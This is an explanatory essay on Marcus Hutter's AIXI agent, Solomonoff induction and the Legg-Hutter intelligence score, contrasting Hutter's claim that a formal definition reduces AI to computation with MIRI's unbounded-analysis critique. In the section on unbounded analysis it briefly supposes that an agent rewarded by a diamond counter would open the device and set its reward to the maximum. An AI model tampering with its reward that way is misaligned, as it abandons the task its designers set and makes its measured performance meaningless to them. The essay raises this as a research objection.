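# Can a universal formal definition of general intelligence reduce the AI problem to a computational one?

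## The formal definition of an ideal agent

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal agent that would learn to act well in a vast range of possible worlds, though no computer can run it. Does such a definition settle what general intelligence is, so that building an artificial one is only a computational problem?

Hutter has argued that a universal formal definition of general intelligence reduces the AI problem to a computational one, though critics dispute this on several grounds. His definition combines decision theory, which covers how to act when the odds are known, with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s, which covers what to expect when the odds are unknown.

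### Action, observation and reward

In this theory, every task is an exchange between an agent and an environment that runs in numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible.

The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. The environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every possible history and new action.

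Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), supervised by Hutter, illustrates this with a coin game. In each cycle, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses before they settle how many will land heads. A right guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the faces of the coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or zero. If the coins are fair, exactly one lands heads half the time, so the best policy is always to guess "one". If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, both land heads 64% of the time and exactly one does 32% of the time, so the best policy is always to guess "two".

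The agent needs a way to find out what it is supposed to do. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, rejected building the goal in, because that would limit each agent to one goal. They also rejected explaining the goal in words, because that presupposes an agent that understands language. They chose reward instead, which is how people train a dog. Whoever designs the environment can set many different tasks by deciding what earns reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of chess, with +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times.

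"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle with one that spends 90 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.1, and then earns 1 in every cycle. The steady agent is ahead by 50 to 19 after 100 cycles but behind by 500 to 919 after 1,000. Which agent is better depends on how much distant rewards count, which can be settled by giving the agent a finite lifetime of *m* cycles or by discounting later rewards. The simplest version of AIXI has a finite lifetime.

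### When the environment is known

If the agent has a full description of its environment, the best policy is easy to define by working backwards from the last cycle. For every history that could lead to that cycle, the agent calculates the expected reward of each action and selects the best one. It then does the same for the cycle before, where the value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the expected value, already calculated, of the situation it leads to. It repeats this step until it reaches the first cycle. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax because it alternates between an expectation over the environment's responses and a maximum over the agent's actions.

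Working backwards matters because an agent that takes the largest immediate reward can miss a larger one later. In an example from Legg and Hutter, an agent stands at the foot of a playground slide. Resting there gives one sixteenth of the reward that sliding down would give in the same cycle, and climbing gives none. An agent that looks only one cycle ahead will rest forever, while one that looks two cycles ahead will climb.

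None of this was new, and Hutter (2003) does not claim otherwise in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He calls the ease of finding the best policy here "not remarkable", since the unrealistic assumption of a completely known environment has "trivialized everything". A general agent does not know which environment it is in. In the coin game, a policy designed for fair coins would keep guessing "one" long after the tosses had shown that the coins were biased.

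### Programs as hypotheses

Bayesian statistics lets an agent proceed without that knowledge. The agent gives each candidate environment a starting probability, called its prior, and after each observation shifts probability towards the candidates that made the observation likely.

Legg gives an example in which a coin is fair, double-headed or double-tailed, with a prior probability of one third for each, and four tosses all come up heads. A double-headed coin always gives this result, a fair coin gives it one time in sixteen, and a double-tailed coin never does. The updated probabilities are therefore 16/17 for double-headed, 1/17 for fair and 0 for double-tailed. To predict the fifth toss, one averages the three hypotheses' predictions, weighted by these probabilities, rather than choosing a single hypothesis. This gives a probability of 33/34 for heads.

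The calculation took the list of candidates and their priors as given. Equal priors depend on how one draws up the list, so they are less neutral than they look. A fair coin gets a prior of one third if the possibilities are "fair", "biased towards heads" and "biased towards tails", but one half if they are "fair" and "biased". Equal priors are impossible for an infinite list, because infinitely many equal positive priors would add up to more than one.

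Solomonoff took both the list and the priors from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can run any program, so it can imitate any other Turing machine. Choosing one universal machine as the reference machine is in effect choosing a programming language. The list of candidates is then every program the reference machine can run. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Legg and Hutter, points out that this list covers every environment that could physically exist if, as most researchers assume, a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources.

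The priors come from program length. A program of *ℓ* bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The theory requires that no valid program be the beginning of another, so the weights of all programs sum to at most one.

Legg gives the example of a one-line C program that prints the digit 1 forever. A program that prints the digits of π would be at least ten times as long, so random coin tosses would produce that program far less often. The length of the shortest program that produces an object is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K* because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has a high *K* because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to spell it out.

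The resulting starting probabilities are called the universal prior. They give some weight to every computable hypothesis and more to simpler ones, which is a precise form of Occam's razor. For example, most people expect 9 to follow 1, 3, 5, 7, but Legg gives a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 33. Both hypotheses keep some weight under the universal prior, but the odd numbers get most of it because the program that generates them is shorter.

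### Solomonoff induction

Prediction by Bayesian updating from the universal prior is called Solomonoff induction, and it comes with a strong guarantee. Suppose that a sequence of bits comes from some computable probability distribution *μ*, which the predictor does not know. At each step, take the difference between the predicted probability of a 0 and its true probability, and square it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of these squared errors, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most

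$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the bound is about 35. An infinite series of errors can have a finite sum only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities.

The key step of the proof is short. Write *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) for the weighted mixture of all the hypotheses. The true distribution *μ* is one of them and has the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so for any string *x*,

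$$\xi(x) \;\geq\; 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

The mixture therefore always assigns the data at least a fixed fraction of their true probability, however much data there is. The logarithm of that fraction limits the total error.

However, Solomonoff's predictor only observes. Legg compares this to predicting the movements of the planets, where a wrong prediction has no effect on where the planets go. An agent's choices, by contrast, affect what happens next and therefore what it can learn.

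### AIXI in one line

Hutter let the candidate programs take the agent's actions as input, then replaced the known environment *μ* in the expectimax calculation with the mixture *ξ*, leaving the rest unchanged. The resulting agent is called AIXI, from "AI" and the letter *ξ*. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as Solomonoff's theory combined with Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* likens the agent to an ideal scientist who forms hypotheses about the world, prefers simple ones, and must also act well while doing so.

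Written out in full, AIXI's action in cycle *k* is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{o_{k+1} r_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\sum_{q\in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

The last sum runs over *Q*, the set of all programs *q* for the reference machine *U* that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. Each program contributes its weight, $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The total measures how probable these observations and rewards are under the universal prior, given these actions.

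The entries for the first *k* − 1 cycles are fixed because those cycles have already happened. A program that gets any of them wrong drops out of the sum, and AIXI learns only through this elimination. Each program *q* is deterministic, but the definition can handle chance without additions because, as Hutter points out in the 2012 survey, a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

The bracket contains the total reward from the present cycle to the last. The sums and maxima in front of it form the expectimax operation. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max selects the best action at that point. The max over the next action, $a_{k+1}$, is to the right of the sum over $o_k r_k$, so that choice can depend on what the agent has just seen.

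Finally, "arg max" means the action for which the whole expression is largest. The agent takes that action, receives a real observation and reward, and repeats the calculation with the longer history. Strictly, one should divide the program weights by their sum to turn them into probabilities, but Hutter omits this step because the divisor is the same for every action and so doesn't affect which is best.

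Whoever uses the definition has to supply the possible actions and perceptions, the lifetime *m* and the reference machine *U*. How much the choice of *U* matters is disputed. The only assumption about the environment is that a program can generate it.

### An example with two environments

Suppose that only two programs are still consistent with the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 once they are scaled to add up to one. The agent can take action L or action R, with these rewards:

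| Action | Environment A (3 bits, weight 0.8) | Environment B (5 bits, weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| R | 0 | 1 |

With one cycle left, L is worth 0.3. R is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the agent picks L.

With two cycles left, the agent tries R first instead of L. If it starts with L, it learns nothing from the reward of 0.3, since both environments give it. It then faces the same choice again, picks L again, and collects 0.6 in total. If it starts with R, the first reward shows which environment it is in. With probability 0.8 the reward is 0, the environment is A, and the agent switches to L for a total of 0.3. With probability 0.2 the reward is 1, the environment is B, and the agent stays with R for a total of 2. The expected total from starting with R is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.64, which is more than the 0.6 from starting with L.

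The formula contains no term for curiosity. The experiment, R, is the better first action because the second action can depend on its result. If the agent had to commit to both actions in advance, the best plan would be L twice, for 0.6.

Designers of learning agents sometimes add a bonus for novelty to make them explore. Genewein and colleagues contrast this with AIXI, which explores only where it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is sufficiently certain. In the example, the agent has nothing left to test after one try of R, because only one program remains. How much AIXI explores also depends on how likely exploration is to increase its reward. If B's program had 6 bits instead of 5, B's share would fall from one fifth to one ninth, and trying R would be worthwhile only with at least four cycles left.

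The example also shows in what sense AIXI is optimal. If the environment is A, the agent that tries R first earns 0.3, when it could have earned 0.6 by choosing L twice. An agent that knew the environment from the start would average 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.88. No policy that starts without this knowledge, including AIXI, reaches that average. As Genewein and colleagues put it, AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior.

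### The Legg-Hutter score

The same ingredients give a way to grade any agent at all. Legg and Hutter began with informal definitions of intelligence, many of them from psychologists, and distilled them into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here *π* is a policy and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. That limit removes the need to choose a lifetime or a discount rate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's expected total reward in environment *μ*, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. The Legg-Hutter score Υ is the policy's expected total reward averaged over the environments in *E*, weighted by simplicity.

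To illustrate the score, Legg and Hutter rank some simple agents by argument rather than calculation. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom, because it exploits no regularity in any environment. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations, and usually repeats the best one, does better. It also outranks Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. Chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one, so it carries little weight in the sum, and Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns in other environments.

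AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward in a mixture of the environments, and a policy's expected reward in that mixture equals its score. The score is the weighted average of the policy's expected rewards in the individual environments. Mixing the environments first, with the same weights, and then taking the expected reward gives the same number.

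The two-environment example can serve as a check. If we halve all its rewards, so that no total exceeds 1, and use the original weights of 1/8 and 1/32, choosing L twice scores about 0.047 and trying R first scores 0.05. The ratio is the same as that of 0.6 to 0.64.

AIXI's one-line formula counts every program, while the score counts each environment once, weighted by the length of its shortest description. AIXI is exactly optimal under the score only if both use the same weights. Legg states a theorem that the two weightings agree up to a constant factor for sequence prediction, and the literature generally treats them as interchangeable.

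AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the connection is "not coincidental", because the score derives from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter built to reflect AIXI's equations. The case for both the score and AIXI has to rest on the informal definition and on how faithfully the mathematics captures it.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

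No program can calculate AIXI's actions in general. The last sum in the formula covers infinitely many programs, and deciding whether a program belongs in it requires knowing what the program will output. Some programs run for a very long time before they produce the next symbol, and others run forever without producing it. Telling the two apart is known as the halting problem, and no general method can do it. The same problem affects the Legg-Hutter score, because an environment may have a very short program that takes so long to run that nobody can identify it.

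Hutter describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate it and improve with more computing time, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for modest gains. Legg and Hutter add that working out the expected rewards would be infeasible in practice even if Kolmogorov complexity were computable. With two possible actions and two possible responses per cycle, looking 10 cycles ahead means comparing about a million futures, and looking 100 cycles ahead, more than 10<sup>60</sup>.

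## The claim that only computation remains

No computer can run AIXI, but Hutter has never regarded this as a fatal flaw. He claims that the definition turns a vague problem, how to build something intelligent, into an exact one that is very hard to compute.

Hutter has worded this claim differently over the years. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), he conceded that he seemed to have moved the AI problem "just to a different level", which "presents, in no way, a solution", but still wrote that "we have reduced the AI problem to (mere) computational questions". By 2003 he had softened the concession, writing only that the move "does not present a practical solution". The abstract of his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) omits the concession and contains the shortest version of the claim, that the theory "reduces the conceptual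 problems to pure computational ones". In lecture slides with the same title as the book, he is more cautious and puts a question mark after the statement that AIXI is a formal solution to the AI problem.

In a footnote to the 2000 report, Hutter defines a formal solution as a rigorous mathematical definition that specifies the solution uniquely. "Solution" never means a working program here. Under this definition, writing down the rule for perfect play solves chess, even if no machine could ever follow it.

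### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unlimited computing power would not make AI trivial, because many of the tasks that call for intelligence are not well-defined problems.
2. Every such task is a case of maximising reward in an unknown environment.
3. AIXI completely specifies the ideal agent for that setting.
4. What remains is therefore to approximate AIXI with limited resources, which is a computational problem.

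The first premise makes the claim interesting. With unlimited computing power, a machine could play perfect chess by searching through every possible game. Hutter argues that it still could not drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody has said exactly what a program for these tasks would have to achieve. If every AI problem were as precisely defined as chess, AI would already be a computational problem, and there would be nothing to reduce.

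The 2003 chapter contains a weaker and a stronger version of the second premise. Its introduction describes "most, if not all" known facets of intelligence as cases of maximising some quantity, while its conclusion extends this to "all tasks that require intelligence". The difference matters because the reduction covers only tasks that can be described as maximising some quantity.

The conclusion depends on separating how much experience an agent needs from how much computing it does. Hutter calls this separation one of his key insights and illustrates it with code-breaking. In the RSA cipher, the public key is the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. A program that finds them by brute force and then decrypts the message is short, so AIXI would need little experience to learn to do this. The program would be hopelessly slow, but AIXI's definition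 does not take running time into account.

Hutter himself raises a serious objection to the conclusion. The first *n* binary digits of a number called Ω contain the answers to 2<sup>*n*</sup> problems that no general method can decide. Hutter suggests that evolution, which has performed an enormous amount of computation, might have encoded something like Ω in human genes, where it guides human reasoning. A short formula would then lack the important part. In 2000, he concluded that in this case "a simple formal definition of AI is principally impossible", but in 2003 he wrote instead that it would be "principally impossible to derive an efficient algorithm" from such a definition. Under the 2003 version, the definition would still stand and the AI problem would still reduce to a computational one, but it might be one that nobody could solve by starting from the definition.

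### Translating problems into the framework

The evidence for the second premise is a series of translations. Hutter takes a class of problems, states it in its own terms, and rewrites it as an exchange between an agent and an environment. He then compares the best policy in the two versions, assuming that the agent knows the relevant probabilities, and finally replaces those probabilities with the universal mixture *ξ*. He does this for four classes:

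| Problem class | Action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence prediction | A guess at the next bit | None needed | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Strategic games | A move | The opponent's reply | The result at the end of the game, 0 before |
| Function minimisation | A candidate *y* | The value *f*(*y*) | −*f*(*y*) |
| Supervised learning | An answer | A labelled example or a question | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |

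Function minimisation, the search for the *y* that makes *f*(*y*) as small as possible, can serve as the full example. The *y* could be the shortest route through a set of towns, the cheapest way to build a car, or the painting that a certain person dislikes least. In cycle *k* the solver proposes a candidate $y_k$ and receives its value $z_k = f(y_k)$. The function *f* is unknown, but the solver has a probability *μ* for each function that *f* might be. The goal is to make the sum of the values over *m* tries as small as possible.

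A solver that considers only its next try can get stuck, like the agent that rests forever at the foot of the slide. If the first candidate turns out to have a value of 2 and the only other one has an expected value of 2.5, the solver proposes the first one every time and never learns whether the second is better. The best policy therefore has to plan to the last try:

$$y_k := \arg\min_{y_k}\sum_{z_k}\cdots\min_{y_m}\sum_{z_m}\,(z_1+\cdots+z_m)\;\mu(y_1z_1\ldots y_mz_m)$$

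Here *μ*(…) is the probability that the candidates have these values.

To make this a task for an agent, we treat each candidate as an action, its value $z_k$ as the observation, and $-z_k$ as the reward. The environment gives probability *μ* to an observation and reward if the reward is the negative of the observation, and zero otherwise. When we put this into the expectimax formula, every maximum over a sum of −*z* becomes a minimum over a sum of *z*. The agent therefore chooses exactly the same candidates as the solver.

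Replacing *μ* with *ξ* is less well supported. AIXI is not told that it is minimising a function. It has to learn that each reward depends only on the latest action and that the observation adds no information to the reward. Hutter expects this to be easy, because every cycle supplies another data point about a simple rule, but he does not prove it. He did prove that a related solver, built only for minimisation, tries every candidate on a finite list if its lifetime is long enough, but he had no rigorous result about the quality of its guesses.

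The translation is pointless for the route through the towns, known as the travelling salesman problem. Anyone can add up the length of a route, so *f* is known. An agent that knows *f* names the shortest route in its first cycle, because the definition sets no limit on computation and the agent can check every route. Hutter calls this "unacceptable from a performance perspective", since it replaces a hard computation with an impossible one. The framework helps only where nobody can write *f* down, as with the painting, where *f* is in someone's head. This agrees with the first premise, because the reduction doesn't help with problems that were computational from the start.

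For the other three classes, too, the translation is better established than the prediction that AIXI would do well. In chess against a perfect opponent, an agent that knows the rules and how its opponent plays provably plays perfectly itself. AIXI would have to learn the rules from the results of many games. In Hutter's informal account of how this might happen, AIXI first makes illegal moves, loses at once, and so learns which moves are legal. Then it learns to put off defeat. Eventually it wins by luck, or guesses that checkmating the opponent is good because being checkmated is bad, and from then on it beats every grandmaster. It could also exploit a weak opponent's mistakes, which standard perfect play does not do.

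In supervised learning, a teacher shows the agent labelled examples, such as pictures of trees with the word "tree", and sometimes asks for the label. AIXI responds only to reward, so it is not obvious that it would use the examples. Hutter argues that the shortest programs that reproduce many examples must already contain the rule that connects pictures with labels. AIXI then only has to learn from rewards to answer questions with that rule, which takes a small, fixed amount of information. Without examples, it would have to learn the whole rule from rewards.

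Hutter could prove only a weak bound on AIXI's mistakes even in sequence prediction, which ought to be the easiest case because AIXI is built on Solomonoff's predictor. An agent learns less from a mistake than the predictor does. Hutter could show only that each mistake rules out at least one misleading program, whereas in Solomonoff's setting each mistake rules out half of them, measured by weight. His bound therefore grows as 2<sup>*K*</sup>, where *K* is the complexity of the sequence, and allows about 10<sup>30</sup> mistakes when *K* is 100 bits. He believed a far better bound exists, based on what he called "only weak arguments". Nine years later, he still described the rigorous results on this point as weak and limited.

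### "Complete" and "sound"

By 2012 Hutter was describing the theory as the first "sound and complete" mathematical theory of rational intelligence. He calls AIXI complete because its definition leaves no gaps to fill in later, whereas Bayesian statistics leaves the choice of prior to its users. He calls it sound because its definition contains no internal contradictions, which are hard to avoid in systems that reason by logical deduction from a large store of facts.

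Few definitions of intelligence have these virtues, but a complete and consistent formula can still define the wrong thing. Hutter also qualifies the first virtue, saying that AIXI is "essentially uniquely defined" once someone has chosen a "reasonable" reference machine and a lifetime.

Whether AIXI has everything people mean by intelligence is a separate question. In 2003, Hutter wrote that it "does not lack any important known property of intelligence". In his 2012 survey, he goes through these properties one by one and is more careful. Some are part of AIXI's definition: it plans by alternating maxima and sums, its whole purpose is to learn from reward, and its memory is perfect because it keeps the entire history. For a few others, Hutter cites proofs, such as one that AIXI comes to predict its environment correctly.

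He expects most of these abilities to emerge but has not shown that they do. AIXI's design does not include logical deduction, and he thinks it would be very interesting to show that AIXI learns to reason logically because this brings reward. He expects creativity to appear for the same reason, since creative people are often more successful, but notes that nobody has yet formalised or proved this. He asks whether AIXI is self-aware without answering, and he leaves consciousness to philosophers. All these expectations depend on the inference that AIXI, as the best possible collector of reward, must have whatever abilities help to collect it. If that inference is right, a list of human abilities does not undermine the definition. But some of the optimality results behind it have since turned out to be weaker than they looked.

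Hutter explains how one line of mathematics could cover so much by comparing it to other short formulas with rich consequences. Repeating the rule $z \to z^2 + c$ produces endlessly intricate fractals, and the equations of quantum electrodynamics produce all of chemistry. He makes the same comparisons in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter* episode, where he claims that intelligence, too, "can be explained or described in one single equation". The comparisons show that a complicated phenomenon can have a short description, but they are not evidence that this equation is the right one for intelligence. The survey also limits the claim to ideal rational behaviour, since a model of human intelligence is "probably going to be messy".

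### Deriving the agent from axioms

A stronger defence of the third premise would derive AIXI from principles that everyone accepts. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, attempted this with four principles, which they call computability, rationality, indifference and time consistency. All four constrain what an agent does and are stated without reference to beliefs or probabilities.

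They begin with prediction. Computability requires the agent to state its prediction as a program for the reference machine. Rationality constrains the agent's bets on which program is producing the data. If the agent accepts a bet, it must be willing to turn down the other side. If it accepts two bets, it must also accept them together, and at higher or lower stakes. It must be willing to take a bet it cannot lose, and must take one it is certain to win.

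Sunehag and Hutter proved that any agent that meets these conditions acts as if it gave each program a probability and accepted the bets with a positive expected gain. For example, suppose that only programs A and B are possible, and that a bet pays 3 if A is true and loses 1 if B is. An agent that is equally willing to take either side of this bet acts as if A had a probability of one quarter.

Indifference determines the initial values of these probabilities. The agent treats 0 and 1 as equally likely for each bit of a program, which gives the weights of the universal prior. Time consistency means that the agent then changes the probabilities by Bayesian updating. Together the four principles give Solomonoff induction. Sunehag and Hutter extend this to AIXI by replacing computable sequences with computable environments and letting the agent choose between policies instead of predictions.

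According to Sunehag and Hutter, all four principles are necessary. Without rationality, an agent could choose the same short program every time. Without indifference, it could start with any beliefs, and without time consistency, it could later change its mind about what those beliefs had been.

The derivation makes AIXI look less like one proposal among many, but its principles assume more than they seem to. Indifference, like equal priors for a coin, depends on how one describes the possibilities. In the paper's example, a closed box contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. The carrot gets a probability of one half if the description first separates vegetables from fruit, but one third if each object has its own letter. For programs, the reference machine serves as the description, and Sunehag and Hutter take it as given.

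The step to AIXI also needs an extra assumption, which they call "somewhat restrictive": the stakes must shrink towards zero along the list of environments. They report that dropping it requires another axiom. The rationality conditions also apply to an agent that has a verdict on every possible bet over infinitely many programs. No real agent could work out so many verdicts, so these are conditions on an ideal agent. They offer no argument here that intelligence can be defined without mentioning limited resources.

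### Definition first, computation later

Hutter addresses that doubt in *Computability in Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for a machine learning blog. Most AI researchers look for efficient algorithms from the start. Hutter considers four reasons for this and finds none convincing.

The first is that AI belongs to computer science, where researchers look for efficient algorithms for well-defined problems. Hutter replies that no real-world problem benefits from being confined to one discipline, and asks where the mathematicians are.

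The second reason is that definitions and efficient programs have to develop together, because a definition made in isolation would be useless or misleading. Here Hutter appeals to the history of other fields. Under John von Neumann's minimax rule for two-player games, each player chooses the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Nobody can follow the rule fully in chess, but it is "the cornerstone of most practical approximations".

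He finds the same pattern in physics, where each new fundamental theory seems harder to compute with than the last. In a reply under the post, he ranks ten theories by this difficulty. People can work with Kepler's and Newton's laws by hand, but relativity and the quantum theory of a single particle require a computer. Later quantum theories are usable only after drastic simplification, and string theory may be impossible to compute with. He argues that physicists found these theories through symmetry, consistency, elegance and experiment, and that computational difficulty was only a nuisance to them.

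A third reason is that intelligence and computation may be too closely connected to separate. Hutter admits that one could define intelligence as efficient decision-making, but he thinks this settles the matter by definition. Everyone eventually wants a fast algorithm, just as they do for finding prime numbers, but they still start from a definition of "prime" that doesn't involve algorithms.

The fourth is that AI would be trivial without computational limits, since one could search through all possible solutions and pick the best. Hutter answers with his first premise, that "best" has no agreed meaning in AI. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, depends on a human's informal judgement. "Maximise expected reward" is incomplete until someone specifies which probabilities to use. He writes in *Computability in Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is the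 first complete and formal criterion, and that "no flaw has yet been identified" in it.

One objection from readers of the post was that an approximation of AIXI could fall short of the ideal by an arbitrary and uncontrolled amount. Hutter replied that the same is true of a chess program that looks only some moves ahead and estimates the rest, but that starting from the minimax ideal has still worked for many games.

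The analogies are good evidence that a definition can be useful long before anyone can compute with it, but they are weaker support for this particular definition. In each analogy, there is an independent standard for judging the ideal and every approximation to it. Chess players agreed on what counts as winning before von Neumann was born, nobody disputes which small numbers are prime, and physicists have experiments. For general intelligence, AIXI itself is supposed to provide the standard.

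### The 2026 assessment

Hutter and Legg returned to the theory with twelve co-authors in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., 2026). The report still gives AIXI a central place, calling it "the strongest known theoretical upper bound for machine intelligence". It also uses the Legg-Hutter score to give its informal notions of human-level and superhuman AI some formal grounding, though it describes this use as "not literal".

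They don't repeat the claim that only computation remains. They write that practical algorithms that scale up remain "elusive", and they judge that Universal AI, their name for the theory, has not been the main driver of modern AI. They think the theory gives some support to current methods, because training a large model to predict text resembles an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but they call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They also write that superintelligent systems may arrive before anyone has unified the theory with the practice of deep learning.

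Genewein and colleagues also list shortcomings that are not computational. AIXI does not belong to the class of environments it considers, so it cannot model itself as part of its world, although they cite recent work that addresses this. Average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in ours. The choice of reference machine, which theorists often treat as irrelevant, may in practice be more than a "theoretical nuisance". All three shortcomings concern the definition itself, so more computing power would not remove them.

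This contrasts with "no flaw has yet been identified", though a report with fourteen authors may not reflect Hutter's own confidence. The analogy has also changed. The web page for *Universal Artificial Intelligence* presents AIXI as a gold standard that practical programs should aim for, in the way that chess programs approximate minimax. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for building a modern combustion engine. A chess programmer can simplify the minimax rule until it runs, whereas an engineer who knows from thermodynamics how efficient an engine could be must still work out how to build one.

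## The view that the definition is a useful tool but not a solution

Some researchers find AIXI useful for reasoning about machines that nobody has built. They accept that Hutter defined the ideal agent for one kind of task. But they deny that the only remaining problem is computational, because there are other tasks for which nobody could write the right program even for an unlimited computer.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI systems safe, based much of its research in the 2010s on this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were the view's main advocates there.

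### Unbounded analysis

MIRI's researchers call their method unbounded analysis. The essay *Unbounded analysis* defines an unbounded solution as a program that would solve a problem with unlimited computing power. A bounded solution works on a real computer. Anything that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one, so a researcher without an unbounded solution cannot have a bounded one either. According to the essay, such a researcher is "in some sense confused about the nature of the cognitive work".

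A definition reduces a problem to a computational one if someone can use it to write down the program. Suppose a philosopher proposes that a chess computer should always play the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and gives this quantity a Greek letter. A programmer could not write the part that calculates goodness, even though the proposal looks formal. A programmer could write a program that searches every line of play to the end, although the search would never finish in practice.

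AIXI passes this test for a very large class of problems, so Yudkowsky (2015) treats it as a central example of the method. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, illustrates this with an indestructible box that displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. Given enough computing power, a version of AIXI limited to programs up to a certain size would become very good at answering. Soares concludes that researchers know how to solve any reinforcement learning problem by brute force, though he adds that this is far from solving one in practice.

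He then gives a problem that he thinks nobody could solve by brute force. A computer the size of Jupiter controls factories and laboratories, and its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that it runs to get the predicted reward, without needing to know what happens inside them. A diamond maker would have to look inside each predicted future and count the diamond there. Nobody knows how to find the carbon atoms in an arbitrary program, or how the agent should keep counting once it discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

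Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call this the ontology identification problem. They credit Solomonoff and Hutter with specifying which worlds an agent should consider, how to weight them and how to score the agent, but only for an agent that is separate from its environment and cares only about what it observes.

Hutter's framework can express the diamond problem by having a supervisor or a sensor reward the agent for each diamond. Soares objects that this is a different task. If the agent can tamper with the device that gives the reward, the plan with the highest reward is probably to open the device and set the reward to its maximum. Whether AIXI covers the diamond problem therefore depends on whether making diamonds is the same goal as getting a high reading on a diamond counter.

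### From Poe to Shannon

MIRI's favourite evidence for the method comes from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that seemed to play chess. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it, partly on the grounds that no machine could play chess. He wrote that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but in chess no particular move follows from the position, and the opponent's free choice would upset any fixed sequence.

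Poe saw that chess is hard for a machine because a game can continue in so many ways, but he didn't realize that a machine could examine every possible reply instead of predicting the opponent's. Shannon (1950) used this idea in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. His ideal program lists every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then works backwards by von Neumann's minimax rule. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but it would have to cover about 10<sup>120</sup> games. Shannon therefore turned to programs that look only a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the resulting positions, for example by counting the pieces.

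Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, after several more basic discoveries. The essay on unbounded analysis uses this delay to show how far an unbounded solution can be from a bounded one. It also points out that Deep Blue's code would have helped Poe less than Shannon's outline, because the code is far more complicated. Soares and Fallenstein add that nobody could have justifiably trusted a chess program's rules of thumb without first understanding the search those rules shorten.

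The example refutes Poe, and it shows that a procedure nobody can run may still clear up a confusion. It is weaker evidence that an ideal should come first. *History of Chess Engines* (2026) describes Shannon's paper as mainly a framework for playing under severe limits, through approximate evaluation and selective search. Since the ideal and the approximations appeared together, we cannot tell how much the ideal contributed by itself. *Unbounded analysis* also attributes Shannon's advantage over Poe mostly to the work of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on what machines can compute. Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields the application came before the theory, and they insist on theory first only where mistakes could kill people.

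Chess may also be a poor guide to general intelligence. The AI researcher Richard Ngo notes in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI has met several of its grand challenges, including chess, with systems much less general than people expected to need.

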